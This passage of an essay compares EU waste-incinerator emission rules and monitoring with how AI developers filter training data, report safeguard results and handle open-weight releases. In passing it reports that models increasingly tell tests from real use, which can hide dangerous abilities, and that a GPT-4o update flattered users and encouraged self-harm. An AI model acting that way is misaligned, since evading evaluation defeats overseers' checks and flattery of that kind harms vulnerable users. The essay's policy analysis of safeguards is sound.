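| Mercury | 0.05 mg | Twice a year |
| Cadmium and thallium together | 0.05 mg | Twice a year |
| Dioxins and furans | 0.1 ng | Twice a year |

Operators correct their readings to a standard oxygen content, so a plant cannot meet a limit by diluting its gas with air. The EU's 2019 standards are stricter than the table and normally require continuous measurement of mercury. The European Commission (2019) also expects authorities to set permit limits that keep normal emissions within the levels achieved by the best available techniques. Neuwahl and colleagues explain that officials, companies and environmental groups exchanged data on existing plants' performance to derive those levels.

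An automatic system has to stop feeding waste into the furnace if the furnace gets too cool, or if the instruments show that a fault in the gas cleaning has pushed emissions over a limit. A plant may not burn waste while over a limit for more than four hours at a stretch or 60 hours a year, about 0.7 per cent of the year. Even in those hours, the half-hour average for dust must not exceed 150 milligrams, 15 times the daily limit.

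How much a plant sorts its waste does not determine whether it meets the EU's emission limits. The Chinese plant released 0.12 nanograms of dioxin per cubic metre when it burned sorted waste, which would exceed the EU limit of 0.1 if the researchers measured it on the same basis as the EU does. Under the directive, a European plant that sorts its waste may be allowed to run fewer tests for metals and dioxins, but only if it proves that its emissions are low.

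Stack measurement also has gaps. Two dioxin tests of at most eight hours each cover about 0.2 per cent of a year. Operators also subtract a margin for measurement error, so a dust reading of 12 milligrams can count as 9. Dioxin emissions can be far higher during start-up, and an amendment now requires operators to estimate them from regular measurements, for example every three years. An earlier incineration directive, also on EUR-Lex, describes meeting the emission limits as "necessary but not sufficient" for complying with the EU's wider pollution rules.

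### What AI developers disclose

Any EU incinerator that can burn at least two tonnes of waste an hour must publish its emissions and compare them with the limits. AI developers publish some results, but seldom enough about their filters for outsiders to judge the filters.

The company Reflection trained its open-weight model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the categories of text that Reflection filtered out for safety but gives no amounts or error rates. Casper and colleagues found that the documents published with models often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing this took. These omissions make it hard to explain why filtering works in some cases and not in others. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who found one way of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model.

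Reflection reports that, on average, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. It scored 52 per cent on 107 written questions about practical virology, compared with 21.1 per cent for human experts. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and do not test whether anyone could carry out the work, but the score shows that Beam has substantial knowledge of virology. This is unsurprising because the filters that Reflection describes did not target biology.

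These scores are the closest equivalent to emissions measurements at an incinerator's stack, but there is no legal limit to compare them with. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if equally capable ones are already available. But an incinerator could pass such a test by being no dirtier than its neighbours, and the test could also allow risk to grow through a long series of small increases. If each release could be 5 per cent more dangerous than the last without counting as a material change, the danger would double in about 14 releases.

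The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that evidence of how well safeguards work in real use is limited. It also describes the EU's non-binding code of practice for AI developers, whose signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. This commitment concerns results, but incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas a dust monitor can reveal a torn filter before anyone notices harm.

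EU waste plants may discard no more than ten daily emission averages a year because of faulty instruments. The monitoring of AI safeguards also lacks a rule like this for missing data. For example, Anthropic's biological classifiers logged nothing from its contractors' chats for about eleven months.

Acting on a bad result is easier for some models than for others. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way, because people were downloading one version of it more than three million times a month.

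### A shared filter

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. It adds that researchers do not yet understand which abilities this works for, or how to do it well at scale. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the statement, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. The consensus and the *International AI Safety Report* agree that filtering is promising. However, Stephen Casper helped to write both, as well as the study by O'Brien and colleagues, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the documents were independent.

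The Singapore group proposes that developers share filters for content such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making biological weapons. They argue that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from training on such content. Sharing could also save smaller companies the cost of building their own.

It would have a less obvious advantage too. Suppose that five developers each build a filter with 99 per cent recall, and that their misses are independent. The chance that a dangerous document gets into at least one of the five models is

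1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

An attacker can then choose the model that learned from the document. If all five developers use the same filter, the chance that the document gets through is only 1 per cent, but if it does, it will reach every model. Having filters that miss different documents is an advantage when they all protect one model, but a disadvantage when each protects a different model and the attacker needs only one.

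More seriously, the proposal concerns narrow filters, but the best results came from a broad one. The strong biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues probably removed mostly ordinary science, while the narrower filter of Chen and colleagues had a much smaller effect. Every developer can do without weapon recipes, but one that removes general biology from its training data may fall behind competitors that keep it.

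Publishing a filter would also help people looking for hazardous text, since they could run it on web pages and keep whatever it rejects. Developers could share it privately instead, but then independent researchers could not test it.

### Sorting as one stage of several

One of the textbook guidelines Bartha lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an analogy becomes more plausible as its conclusion becomes weaker. Waste plants support the weaker conclusion that upstream screening of AI data is worth having as one stage of several, provided that someone measures the final result and can act on it.

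This version requires only that screening removes some hazards more cheaply or reliably than later stages could, and that measurement would reveal a failure of all the stages together. It doesn't require anyone to know what hazards remain after screening, or harm to fall in proportion to what the filter removes. A company that runs its own model can arrange its safeguards this way by filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, checking requests and answers, and withdrawing the model if the results are bad.

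Results are harder to measure for a model than for a furnace. Regulators can set a limit on dust in milligrams, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Flue gas is also the same whether or not it is being measured, while Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues hope to put numerical bounds on AI risk, as engineers can for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but accept that current methods cannot give strong assurances about leading models. They have also made society's ability to withstand failures a separate research area, because efforts to prevent harm have not been enough.

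The developer of an open-weight model has to measure what the model can do before releasing it, because nobody can cut off its inputs afterwards. Since users can retrain the model, the developer would have to fine-tune it on dangerous material, as an attacker might, and then test it. The Singapore group notes that such tests are uncommon and that researchers do not yet know how to estimate the worst that a determined user could achieve.
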